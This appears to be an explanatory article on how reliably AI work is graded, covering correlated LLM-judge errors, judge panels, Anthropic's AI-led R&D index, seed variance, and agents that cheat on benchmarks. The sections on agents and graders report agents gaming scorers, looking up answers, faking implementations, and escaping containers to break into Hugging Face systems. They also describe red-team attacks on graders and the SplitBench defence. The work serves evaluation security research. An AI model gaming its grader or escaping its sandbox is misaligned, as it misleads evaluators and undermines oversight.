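Shared gaps in knowledge don't explain every bad approval either. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) found only a weak correlation between how well 11 models answered questions and how well they judged answers. In *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, Bandyopadhyay (2026) gave two models a passage containing the information they needed. On three of four datasets, they were better at answering questions than at judging their own answers, and their attention to the passage was three to five times lower while judging. A judge can still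 miss an error when it has the information to catch it, so a developer can't work out f just from knowing that the judge and the author are the same model.

### Choosing a judge from another developer

The usual remedy is to use a judge from a different company. This should reduce self-preference and family bias, but it reduces correlated errors only if the companies' models make different mistakes.

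Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, using answers from two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the Helm leaderboard, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. After adjustment for factors such as accuracy, coming from the same company was associated with only 2 more percentage points of agreement on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, so changing the developer removes a small part of the overlap. More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

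This isn't a reason to choose a weak judge, because weak judges make more mistakes of their own. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. It gave credit for wrong answers that matched its own, and couldn't give credit for correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

Those leaderboards contain older models, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 models, some from 2026, on ten benchmarks. Its measure of shared wrong answers is 0 when two models agree as often as chance predicts and 1 when they agree as much as possible. The measure accounts for wrong options that almost every model tends to pick.

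To find out which pairs fail together, researchers compared the models' answers to unrelated open-ended questions by compressing the text. Two sets of answers with similar patterns compress better together. Pairs with the most similar patterns had an average shared-error score of 0.167, compared with 0.086 for the least similar pairs. Choosing a judge that writes very differently may therefore halve the excess overlap in errors. Similarity in the meaning of the answers made almost no difference. A developer would do better to compare the mistakes of several possible judges than to choose one by company name.

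### Panels of mixed judges

If one outside judge shares some of the author's errors, a panel might outvote it. How much this helps depends on how often the judges are wrong together. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the equivalent number of independent judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

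The panel was right on 72.0% of the questions, while its best member alone was right on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli's answer key was the majority view of 100 people, and some of the questions divide people sharply, so part of the judges' apparent error may be reasonable disagreement. Still, two other papers report similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, against 90.5% for the best single model. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median of several judges' ratings did not clearly beat the most accurate judge on any of seven datasets.

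This comparison is a little unfair to panels, because a developer can't identify the best judge without some correct answers. Kohli notes that earlier work found panels better than the average single judge, so a panel is a reasonable choice when nobody knows which judge to trust. It should balance model families, since Awuni and colleagues found that changing a balanced panel's make-up altered 18.5% of outcomes.

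Counting every vote as a separate observation also exaggerates the evidence. In one example from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges compared 100 pairs of answers. Treating their 1,000 votes as independent gave a z-score of 2.03, just above the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance, but treating each pair as one observation gave only 1.52.

Some developers send only split votes to a human, which saves work but misses the errors all the judges share. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, and when they were unanimous they were right 90.9% of the time.

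### Human-graded samples and checkable answers

A small human-graded sample can reveal how often a judge approves wrong work. Let s be the share of all work the judge approves, h the share of correct work it approves and f the share of wrong work it approves. The true share of correct work is then

$$p = \frac{s - f}{h - f}$$

For the judge with shared errors in the earlier example, this gives (0.905 − 0.80)/(0.95 − 0.80) = 0.70, the right answer. However, an error of one point in s changes the result by almost 7 points for this judge, but by only 1.3 points for the judge that approves 20% of wrong work. Correcting a bad judge therefore takes a large human-labeled sample. Dorner and colleagues (2025), cited by Kohli, proved that if the judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

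The sample has to include work the judge approved, because that is where the shared errors are. Kim and colleagues also recommend calibrating each pairing of judge and model separately, since a judge may catch one model's mistakes more often than another's. People make mistakes too, and the two annotators whose labels Awuni and colleagues kept agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons.

A test program can grade tasks with checkable answers. It has no learned preferences, and it doesn't share the graded model's gaps in knowledge unless that model also wrote the tests. A model that leaves leap years out of its code may leave them out of its tests too. Where good independent tests exist, they are a better choice than any panel of judges. They don't measure the quality of an essay or the judgement in a research plan, and a judge's error rate on maths may be a poor predictor of its error rate on such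 tasks.

For open-ended work, the evidence favours using an accurate judge from a different model family and checking its grades against a random sample graded by humans. Extra judges are worth adding only if they make different mistakes.

### When the judge is also part of the system

A judge can lose its independence after a developer has checked it. The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes how this could happen with search systems. Researchers confirm that a model judge agrees with human assessors. Developers then build the same judge into their systems, for example to reorder search results or select training data, and human assessors confirm that the systems improve. But as more developers do this, leaderboard rankings increasingly depend on matching the judge, and a system that serves people worse can rank first.

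The article compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results from BM25, an old keyword-based search method. BM25 would then get a perfect score even though it isn't a perfect search engine.

On this account, panels, hidden labels and judges from other families offer only temporary protection, because developers can build any of them into a system as well. The proposed remedy is to collect new human judgements on the current systems in every round. This is an argument, not a measured result, and it doesn't show how quickly the problem develops. It also slightly overstates the difference between people and models, since developers can train systems on past human judgements too, and new ones offer protection only because nobody could have trained on them yet.

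### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's own AI research and development is done by AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

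Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and notes that its own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

The shared model is a reason to check the figure, but it isn't evidence that the figure is wrong. The raters judged how much of a task Claude did, not how good the work was, and the experiments on self-preference didn't test that kind of judgment. Any bias could go in either direction. If the same rater scored both months, a constant bias would cancel out of the increase. Some possible errors don't come from sharing a model. For example, if an engineer gave Claude the key idea in a meeting that left no written record, a human rater reading the same files would miss it too.

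A direct check would have people rate a random sample of the same records without seeing the models' ratings. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they can monitor measures like this one.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined a related question, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarises the conclusion as development about twice as fast as a year earlier. This is a measure of speed, not of the share of work that AI leads, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 26%. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was able to disclose that material was redacted, but readers have to take much of the reasoning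 behind its conclusion on trust.

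## Agents that can reach their own grader

A test program avoids the biases of a model judge, but the code that it tests can interfere with it.

### Why agent tests are exposed

A grader for a coding task, unlike one for a multiple-choice exam, has to run what the agent built, so the agent can keep acting through its code after it has submitted its work. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues explain in *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) that many benchmarks run this code in the container where the agent worked, a closed-off environment on a computer with its own files and programs. The verdict then depends on tests, tools and reports that the agent could have changed.

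In one task from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs, the agent must extend a small programming language called ABS so that `"abcdef"[::2]` returns every second letter, "ace". If the agent learns the expected answer, it can make ABS return "ace" for this one input without adding the feature. If its code can forge the result, the grader records a pass even though the test failed. If the agent can alter the checks, the grader no longer runs the test that the benchmark's designers wrote.

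One test can also affect another. A task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, requires a program that works in both Python and C. The original tests run both versions in one environment, where the Python version can change the outcome of the C test. Houlamy and colleagues found that a program could pass even if its C version printed nothing. They also found that one of their own graders let a submission's output use up all the computer's memory.

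### How often agents cheat

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that evaluates AI models, built an AI tool to search the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman divide the cheating it found into two categories. Solution contamination means the model found information that gave away the answer, such as a published walkthrough or a newer version of the code. Grader gaming means the model exploited a gap in the scoring to get a high score without doing the task as intended.

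On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, 0.3% of the logs contained a success that came from cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, contamination accounted for 0.1% and grader gaming for 0.2%. The rate was 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which asks agents to exploit a particular software vulnerability. Some models crashed the server instead, and the grader counted that as a success.

These figures are lower bounds, and the post dates from late 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models. Almost five points could still reverse the ranking of two models if only one of them cheats. NIST notes that loopholes make comparisons unfair because they penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions.

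Other evaluators have found larger effects. According to NIST, the evaluation company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. The models' performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many of the benchmarks. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic wrote versions of common benchmarks in which the tests contradicted the instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. These rates probably overstate how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, because an agent may be more likely to cheat when it can't succeed honestly.

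Opportunities to cheat are far more common than one would infer from CAISI's figures. BenchJack, an automated auditor, got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving their tasks.

Agents may also look for the grader outside the test environment. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations got past the network controls and broke into systems at Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

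Cheating can greatly change a published result, as METR's time-horizon estimates show. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. Repeating the evaluation would not close the gap between these estimates, because the gap comes from the counting rule.

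### From instructions to an outside verdict

Telling the agent not to cheat is the weakest defence. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026), which presents a set of electrical engineering tasks, calls such an instruction "no safeguard" because nothing forces the agent to follow it. An agent that can open the grader's files might still compare its work with the answers.

An instruction is still worth including because it settles what counts as cheating. Looking up a newer version of a program is normal for a programmer, but it defeats the purpose of a test if the newer version contains the fix. Hamin and Edelman recommend clear rules in the prompt and shared expectations for each benchmark about what agents may use. Otherwise, two evaluators could test the same model under different rules and publish scores that aren't comparable.

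Running the scoring code under a separate user account gives more protection. In METR's Task Standard, a format for agent tasks, the scoring code runs in the agent's container but under another account, so file permissions can keep the agent away from the scorer's files. The scorer still takes its measurements in an environment that the agent has been changing.

In October 2026, the developers of Harbor, the software framework behind Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, proposed a tool that runs submitted code under a restricted account in the grader's container. The tool doesn't let that code report its own result. The expected answers remain in the same container, so they stay secret only if the permissions and the operating system work as intended. Each task's author also has to choose to use the tool and decide which results to trust.

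A fresh container is stronger because it leaves out most of the agent's changes to its own environment. The SWE-bench harness applies the agent's patch to a clean copy of the project and runs the tests there. But the patch's code runs alongside the tests, and the harness reads the verdict from a log written in the same container. The patch may be able to influence that log.

In an experiment cited by Houlamy and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues moved the tests for a set of Terminal-Bench tasks into a separate, clean container and repeatedly strengthened them. The strongest attacker that could read the grading code still succeeded in 63% of its attempts.

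A benchmark can also keep the grading files out of the agent's environment until the agent has finished, as *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) does for programming, web, office and security work. This prevents the agent from reading or changing the tests while it works, but the code it submits can still interfere with them later if they run in the same environment.

The strongest defence is to grade an agent's work outside any environment that the agent's code controls. The code still runs, but it only returns values, which a separate program compares with the correct answers.

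Houlamy and colleagues point out that the known attacks on graders use access that the benchmark itself has given the agent. A more secure container is therefore not a substitute for isolating the grader. If the submitted code can write the report that decides the score, securing the container further does not prevent the attack.

### How SplitBench grades an answer

SplitBench, a framework by Houlamy and colleagues, judges an agent's results where the agent can't reach them. They describe it as the first in the scientific literature to separate running a task's tests from judging the results. MirrorCode, a benchmark published while they were working on SplitBench, also compares outputs outside the agent's containers, but only for tasks in which the agent rebuilds an existing program.

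In the original ABS task, a single test file contains the input `"abcdef"[::2]`, the expected value "ace" and the rule for comparing the two. The file runs in the same environment as the agent's code. SplitBench gives the expected values and the comparison to a trusted program called the Oracle, and leaves only the running of the inputs in the untrusted environment. It then grades the agent's work in five steps:

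1. After the agent's environment has stopped, SplitBench captures the files that the agent changed in the ABS project. It leaves out the project's test files and anything elsewhere on the system, so altered tests and tools stay behind.
2. It replays the work by copying the changed files onto a clean copy of the original project. It then builds the agent's version of ABS.
3. The Oracle sends a challenge, a list of expressions that includes `"abcdef"[::2]` but not "ace", to a fresh environment with no network access.
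4. A small program called the adapter runs each expression and returns an observation. If the new feature works, the observation for this expression is the text "ace". The adapter has no answers and doesn't decide whether the result is right.
5. SplitBench checks that the observation has the right format and size. The Oracle compares every value with the expected one and gives the verdict.

If the agent's code takes over the environment in step 4 and reports that every test passed, the report has no effect because the Oracle only accepts values. The code could return made-up values, but it would pass only if they were correct for every input in the challenge, and the converted ABS task has 109 inputs. If the agent doesn't already know the tests, adding the feature is probably the easiest way to produce the correct values.

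Each test, or group of tests that the original benchmark runs together, gets its own fresh environment. This fixes the task that asks for a program in both Python and C, since the two versions no longer share an environment. When an original test uses random inputs, the Oracle draws them from a seed that the person running the evaluation keeps secret, so even an agent that has read all the grading code can't predict them.

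Some tasks don't need the agent's code to run. In one, the agent looks at a picture of a chessboard and writes the winning moves to a file. The Oracle compares the moves in the file with its answers.

SplitBench counts a crash or timeout in the untrusted environment as a failure, because the agent's code could have caused it. If the container software fails, the attempt is invalid and gets no verdict. Trashchenkov makes a similar distinction when deciding which attempts to repeat. His benchmark repeats an attempt after a dropped connection but not after a poor answer, because repeating poor answers would mean reporting the best of several attempts as if it were the only one.

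### Converting existing benchmarks

A secure grader is of limited use if existing benchmarks have to be rebuilt from scratch, so Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1. They succeeded with 180. For each task, one AI agent rewrote the grading and another reviewed it for faults, and they repeated this until the reviewer approved. The median cost was about $10 per task. The reviewer found something to correct in 173 of the 180 conversions, including at least one security problem in 67, so a single pass without review would not have been safe to use.

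A conversion should also give the same verdicts as the original when no agent is cheating. To test this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol attempt the tasks and then graded the same files with both graders. The verdicts matched in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons.

None of the 18 disagreements came from an error in SplitBench or in a conversion. In five, the original grader counted crashed tests as passes. In twelve, the agent had changed the test files or added tests that didn't work, and the original grader used those files while SplitBench used the benchmark's own. In the last, the program's result depended on timing, so it passed on one run and failed on the next.

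The 98.7% figure excludes some attempts that might have lowered it. SplitBench did not grade seven attempts because of an error in two conversions. If all seven counted as disagreements, the figure would be 98.2%. The figure also excludes five tasks whose original tests check something that a copy of the files doesn't preserve, such as a running server. Another 19 comparisons are excluded for reasons such as tests that never finished.

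Agents also passed about as many tasks with SplitBench as with the original graders. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 121 and 120 tasks in two runs with the original graders, and 118 and 125 with SplitBench. GPT 6.1 Sol passed 142 both times with the original graders, and 140 and 134 with SplitBench. SplitBench may be slightly harder for some agents because it turns off the model provider's web search and allows access only to approved sites.

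### Attacks on the converted tasks

The agents that converted the tasks also wrote 429 attacks on them. The original graders accepted 230 of these attacks, and SplitBench accepted none. The 230 is more informative than the zero because Houlamy and colleagues admitted a conversion only if it rejected every attack written for it.

A separate experiment gives a better test of SplitBench. The researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 to pass each converted task without solving it. The model tried each task once with a description of how SplitBench works and once with the grading code as well, but it never had the hidden data. Its own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts, and 64 of the 307 completed attempts passed.

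| Why the attempt passed | Attacker knew the design | Attacker also had the grading code |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |
| Error in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
| Weak original tests | 14 | 33 |
| Faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Answers already public | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 22 of 139 | 42 of 168 |

Weak original tests caused 47 of the 64 passes, spread over 34 tasks. One task asks the agent to count the tokens in a dataset and write the total to a file. The test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the file, so a long list of guesses can pass if it includes that number. SplitBench keeps each benchmark's tests, so it has the same weakness. When the researchers gave the 47 submissions to the original graders, 40 also passed.

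The two conversion errors were simpler. One converted task didn't check the server the agent was supposed to set up. In the chess task, a comment in the Oracle's code contained the answer. The reviewing agent had approved both, and Houlamy and colleagues say a careful human reader would have noticed them. They recommend that a person check each conversion if nobody will test it with attacks.

The three faked implementations returned the values the Oracle expected but lacked the code the task had asked for. The original graders rejected all three only because the agent had designed them for the converted versions.

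The attacks found no flaws in SplitBench, which is good evidence, with two qualifications. First, Claude Opus 5.5 converted the tasks, reviewed the conversions and carried out the attacks, so it could have missed the same weakness each time. This is the problem of correlated errors again, and attacks by another developer's model would make the result more convincing. Second, the researchers told the model not to try to escape from its container or attack the network controls, because its safeguards otherwise stopped it. The researchers reviewed those parts of the code themselves, but the attacks did not test them.

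The researchers tried the same attacker on the original graders, but the attacker's safeguards intervened in 264 of 360 attempts. Of the 96 completed attempts, 71 passed without solving the task, and SplitBench rejected 55 of those. With so few completed attempts, the exact rates mean little, though they fit the pattern in the 429 earlier attacks.

### What SplitBench cannot grade

SplitBench passes the agent's work from one environment to another as a set of files, which doesn't work for some tasks. Houlamy and colleagues excluded three Terminal-Bench tasks because the result was a running program, such as a server. They excluded four more that set a speed target, because the submitted code controls the environment where it runs, so a time measured there isn't reliable. Other tasks didn't fit because they needed special privileges or changes to parts of the system that SplitBench doesn't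 copy.

Regression tests, which check that a project's existing features still work, are a larger exception. A project can have thousands of them, and the researchers judged that converting each one would take a lot of work and add little. In 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions, SplitBench therefore accepts the original test software's reported passes and failures, which submitted code could forge. An agent can't pass such a task by forgery alone, because the Oracle still checks the new feature by its values. But an agent that adds the feature and breaks something else could hide the damage.

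SplitBench also can't hide answers that are public. Twelve of the 64 successful attacks used only published answers, which the attacker remembered from training or found online. Trashchenkov's benchmark avoids this problem by generating new test cases from a private seed. For example, the generator might change the values in an electrical network and confirm that the new problem still has a solution. Anyone can inspect the generator, but only someone with the seed knows the cases. The method suits engineering calculations, where a program can work out the new answer. It would be harder to use for tasks like adding a feature to existing software.

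*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* instead publishes its tests and reference solutions. Outsiders can rerun every task and look for mistakes, but later models may train on the answers. The developers plan to release new versions, which would reduce that risk but not remove it.

SplitBench can limit which sites an agent reaches but not what it does there, so an agent with network access could still read a published solution or leave information for a later run. The design also assumes that agents cannot escape their containers. During the Hugging Face incident, agents got out of a container and took control of the computer running it. An escape like that would defeat every boundary SplitBench sets up. Houlamy and colleagues suggest that small virtual machines, which isolate programs more strongly, could replace the containers without changing the rest of the design.

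### Rebuilding a service before grading it

A benchmark can rebuild some running services before grading them. *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 136 tasks in which they must write or repair the configuration that turns an application into a working service. When the agent submits, the harness collects only the configuration files named in the task. It then shuts down everything the agent had running, rebuilds the service from those files in a clean environment and runs hidden checks.

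Suppose an agent can't get its database to start automatically and starts it by hand. The service works when the agent checks it, but fails when it is rebuilt from the files, which don't include the manual step. It should fail, because the customer needs the service to start again after a restart. Grading the rebuilt service therefore blocks a way of influencing the grader and makes the test more realistic.

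The checks run in four stages: whether the service builds, whether it becomes ready, whether it behaves correctly and whether it meets the rest of the specification. Some send requests created at the time of grading, so a fixed set of replies won't pass them. Ding and colleagues tried three attacks on 135 of the tasks, and none of the attacks solved a single task. One passed the readiness stage with a meaningless health check but failed the later stages. The researchers designed these attacks themselves, so they are weaker evidence than attempts by an agent free to look for its own.

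One of two isolation faults in early versions of FDE-Bench gave programs on the agent's side access to the connection that controlled the grader's containers. The researchers replaced that setup and now test the isolation directly. They say the isolation protects against accidental and opportunistic access, but not against an agent determined to break out of its container.

The other fault was in the task descriptions, where 58 of the 61 constants used in the hidden checks appeared word for word. A simple program that copied the description into configuration files, without looking at the application, solved the pilot tasks. The score therefore no longer measured the intended skill, even though no agent had cheated. Ding and colleagues discarded the results and rewrote the descriptions. They now release a task only if that program and two other simple strategies, one of which does nothing,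 all fail it.

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem. In this benchmark, a model builds an AI agent for a business task, such as checking invoices, and the agent must see the test invoices to do its job. The evaluation therefore has two phases. The model first builds the agent in an environment that contains only development data. After the model submits the agent, the benchmark starts another environment with new data and runs the agent there.

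The model has finished building the agent by the time the test data appears. The submitted agent can read the invoices, but the model can't use them to improve it. For at least one task, which involves making slides, the test samples stay on the host computer, outside the build environment. FDE-Bench discards whatever was running and rebuilds it from files, while AppSci-Bench keeps the finished agent and changes the data it can read.

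AppSci-Bench also shows why a builder's own tests are a poor substitute for hidden ones. The models building the agents could write tests and use them to improve the agents. In 86 of 132 builds, the agent eventually got a near-perfect score on its builder's tests, which typically had fewer than ten examples. For 13 agents built by Claude Opus 4.8, these scores rose by an average of 16.9 points, while scores on the hidden tests rose by 3.2. Such a gap can arise without cheating, because a model's tests can repeat its own misunderstanding of the task.

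### Reading transcripts without letting them set the score

A grader that looks only at results is hard to mislead, but it doesn't check how the agent got them. One of SplitBench's three faked implementations came from a task to add statistical functions to a software library. The submission instead passed the calculations to another library that already had these functions. The values were right, so the Oracle accepted them. A person reading the transcript or the submitted code could have seen what happened.

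CAISI found its examples of cheating by searching transcripts, and Hamin and Edelman recommend that other evaluators do the same, using AI tools to help people review more transcripts. But the agent writes much of its own transcript, so it might describe a shortcut as a normal solution, and an automated reviewer might accept that description. If the reviewer could change the score, the agent would have a new way to influence its grade.

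Houlamy and colleagues propose that transcript review should inform a human decision and never change the verdict automatically. SplitBench records every request sent to the model in its own log, which the agent can't alter, and treats the ordinary transcript as untrusted. It also stores the evidence from each test, so if a reviewer questions a verdict, someone with the hidden data can recompute it without rerunning the model.

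The objection to this proposal is that a known cheat still counts as a pass until a person acts. This could matter a great deal, as METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show. To address this, an evaluator can publish two scores, one from the grader alone and one that counts a pass as a failure if people have judged it to be cheating. Readers can then see how much the result depends on those judgements. The second score may still be too high, because reviewers won't find every case.

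Transcript review also helps repair the test. If it shows that agents are passing because of a weak check, the benchmark's designers can fix the check and regrade the stored submissions. If agents could look up the answer, they have to attempt the task again under new rules.

Publishing the transcripts would let outsiders check the reviewers' decisions, but it could also reveal the hidden data. Trashchenkov publishes only summary results for his private test cases, because any solution or detailed grading record would disclose an answer. An evaluator who wants outside scrutiny and reusable tests could share the transcripts privately with a trusted reviewer, or publish them after retiring the tasks.

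## Differences between training runs of the same method

Repeating the same training with a different seed may produce a better or worse model. An accurate score for one trained model can therefore be misleading about the training method, even when the agent can't influence its grader.

### How a training seed changes a model

A language model's weights start as random numbers. Training adjusts them a little after each batch of examples, and each adjustment depends on the earlier ones. A change in the initial weights or in the order of the examples therefore affects every later adjustment.

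*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compared the effects of two sources of randomness, initial weights and data order, in small language models. It used five training runs for each option and measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources had independent effects, their variances would add, and changing both would give a standard deviation of about 0.0105. Five runs are too few for a precise comparison, but either change alone seems to produce most of the variation seen when both change.

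Training runs with the same seed can still produce different models. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, retrained one model twice with its original seed and identical initial weights, then compared which harmful prompts got past each model's safety training. The retrained models were barely more alike in this respect than models trained with different seeds. Processors that do many calculations at once may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and these tiny differences can grow during training.

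Reinforcement learning adds another source of randomness, because the model learns from its own attempts. If it happens to find a good strategy early, training makes that strategy more likely, which changes its later attempts. *WinDOM* (2026) reports three such runs, in which models were trained to find items on a computer screen. The seed determined which 8,000 training prompts were used, their order and the attempts the model made. All three runs began with the same partly trained model, and the final test had no randomness, so the differences in score came from this stage of training.

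### Ten evaluations of one trained model

Suppose a researcher trains one model with a new method and one with an old method, then evaluates each model ten times. The first model averages 62 and the second averages 60. The researcher has good evidence that the first model does better on this test, but much weaker evidence that the new method is better.

Let σ_t be the standard deviation between models trained with the same method, and σ_e the standard deviation between evaluations of one model. If the researcher trains m models and evaluates each n times, the standard deviation of the overall average is

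$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_t^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{mn}}$$

If σ_t is 2 points and σ_e is 1 point, evaluating one model ten times gives a standard error of √(4 + 0.1), or about 2.02 points. Further evaluations can't bring this below 2. Training ten models and evaluating each once takes the same number of evaluations but gives √(0.4 + 0.1), or about 0.71 points.

The old method's score is just as uncertain, so the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. If the methods were equally good and the errors were normally distributed, the new one would still lead by two points or more about a quarter of the time. This matters to a company that wants to train its own model with the new method, but not to one choosing between the two existing models.

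*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, accepts some claims from a single seed. One example is a speed improvement, provided the researcher has timed repeated batches to show how much the speed varies. The guide does not accept a two-point gain in accuracy from one seed, because accuracy can vary by more than that between seeds.

*DyCo-RL* (2026) uses a better design, training models with the old and new methods on three training seeds each and keeping the evaluation seed fixed. The new method raised the average score from 47.4 to 49.2 for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 55.8 to 58.1 for a 7-billion-parameter model. As *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* explains, fixing a seed removes the randomness in answers only when the model is exactly the same, so some of that randomness remains in the differences between trained models.

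### Older experiments

Researchers knew about this problem before current language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot to run, using the same algorithm and settings with ten different seeds. They divided the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. A statistical test on the two averages gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016, so the difference could have been mistaken for a clear improvement from a new algorithm.

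Five runs was not an unusually small number. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer. However, ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so one striking split shows that such a false difference can occur, but not how often.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) looked for differences between runs that a standard test would miss. They fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All the runs began with the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small added classifier.

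On MNLI, the standard test, all 100 BERT models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, which is designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks for shared words will predict that it does. On sent
ence pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Someone who trained only one model could have concluded that BERT always relies on the shortcut or that it often avoids it, and the model's MNLI score would not have shown that other runs could behave differently.

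*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later research on the same 100 models. The models that used grammar were in a separate region of weight space from those that relied on shared words. An average over all 100 would therefore mix two kinds of model.

Conversely, models can differ on a test but be about equally good in general. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The standard deviation of the smaller model's error rate between runs was 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on the whole population of similar examples. Most of the apparent difference between runs therefore came from which examples happened to be in the test set. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the difference between runs was real.

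Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured several sources of randomness across five tasks, including image recognition and text classification. They varied one source at a time, with 200 seeds for each source in the training procedure. The choice of examples for training and testing caused the most variance. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the training data. Researchers at the time commonly varied only the initial weights, so their results left out the largest source of variance.

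Settings such as the learning rate also matter, and researchers often choose them with a search that has its own randomness. Ideally, every training run would include a new search, but this takes a lot of computation. Bouthillier and colleagues found that a procedure using 51 times less computation comes closer to this ideal if it varies more of the other sources of randomness together. This makes the average more precise because when runs share one division of the data, they also share the effect of that division on their scores, and averaging doesn't remove it.

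These experiments are now history, and their figures don't tell us how much a current language model would vary.

### Pretraining the same language model again

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied 50 pretraining runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Models of the same size mostly had similar accuracy. Only two runs stood out, both at the largest size, and their loss spiked suddenly during training.

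The models agreed less on individual answers than on overall scores. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. The final kappa was about 0.5, so two models can have nearly the same score while getting different questions right.

Some abilities also appear with one seed and not another. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models from this collection a sequence of numbers that starts to repeat and asked for the next one. At the smaller sizes, models trained with some seeds never learned to do this. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, the models trained with all ten seeds learned it, but at different points in training. Two researchers who each trained one model of each size might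 therefore see the ability appear suddenly at different sizes.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in a more recent model. Repeating full pretraining many times would have taken too much compute, so they replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random weights and trained the model further. They did this 80 times for each mix of training data. When 10% of the data came from the multiple-choice test MMLU, the models formed two groups. One group scored near 0% because it hadn't learned the answer format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. A larger model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently learned the format from the same mix.

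An average is a poor summary of such results. If half the models score 0% and half score 30%, the average is 15%, which none of them scored. Reporting each run's score, or at least the share of runs that succeeded, would avoid this.

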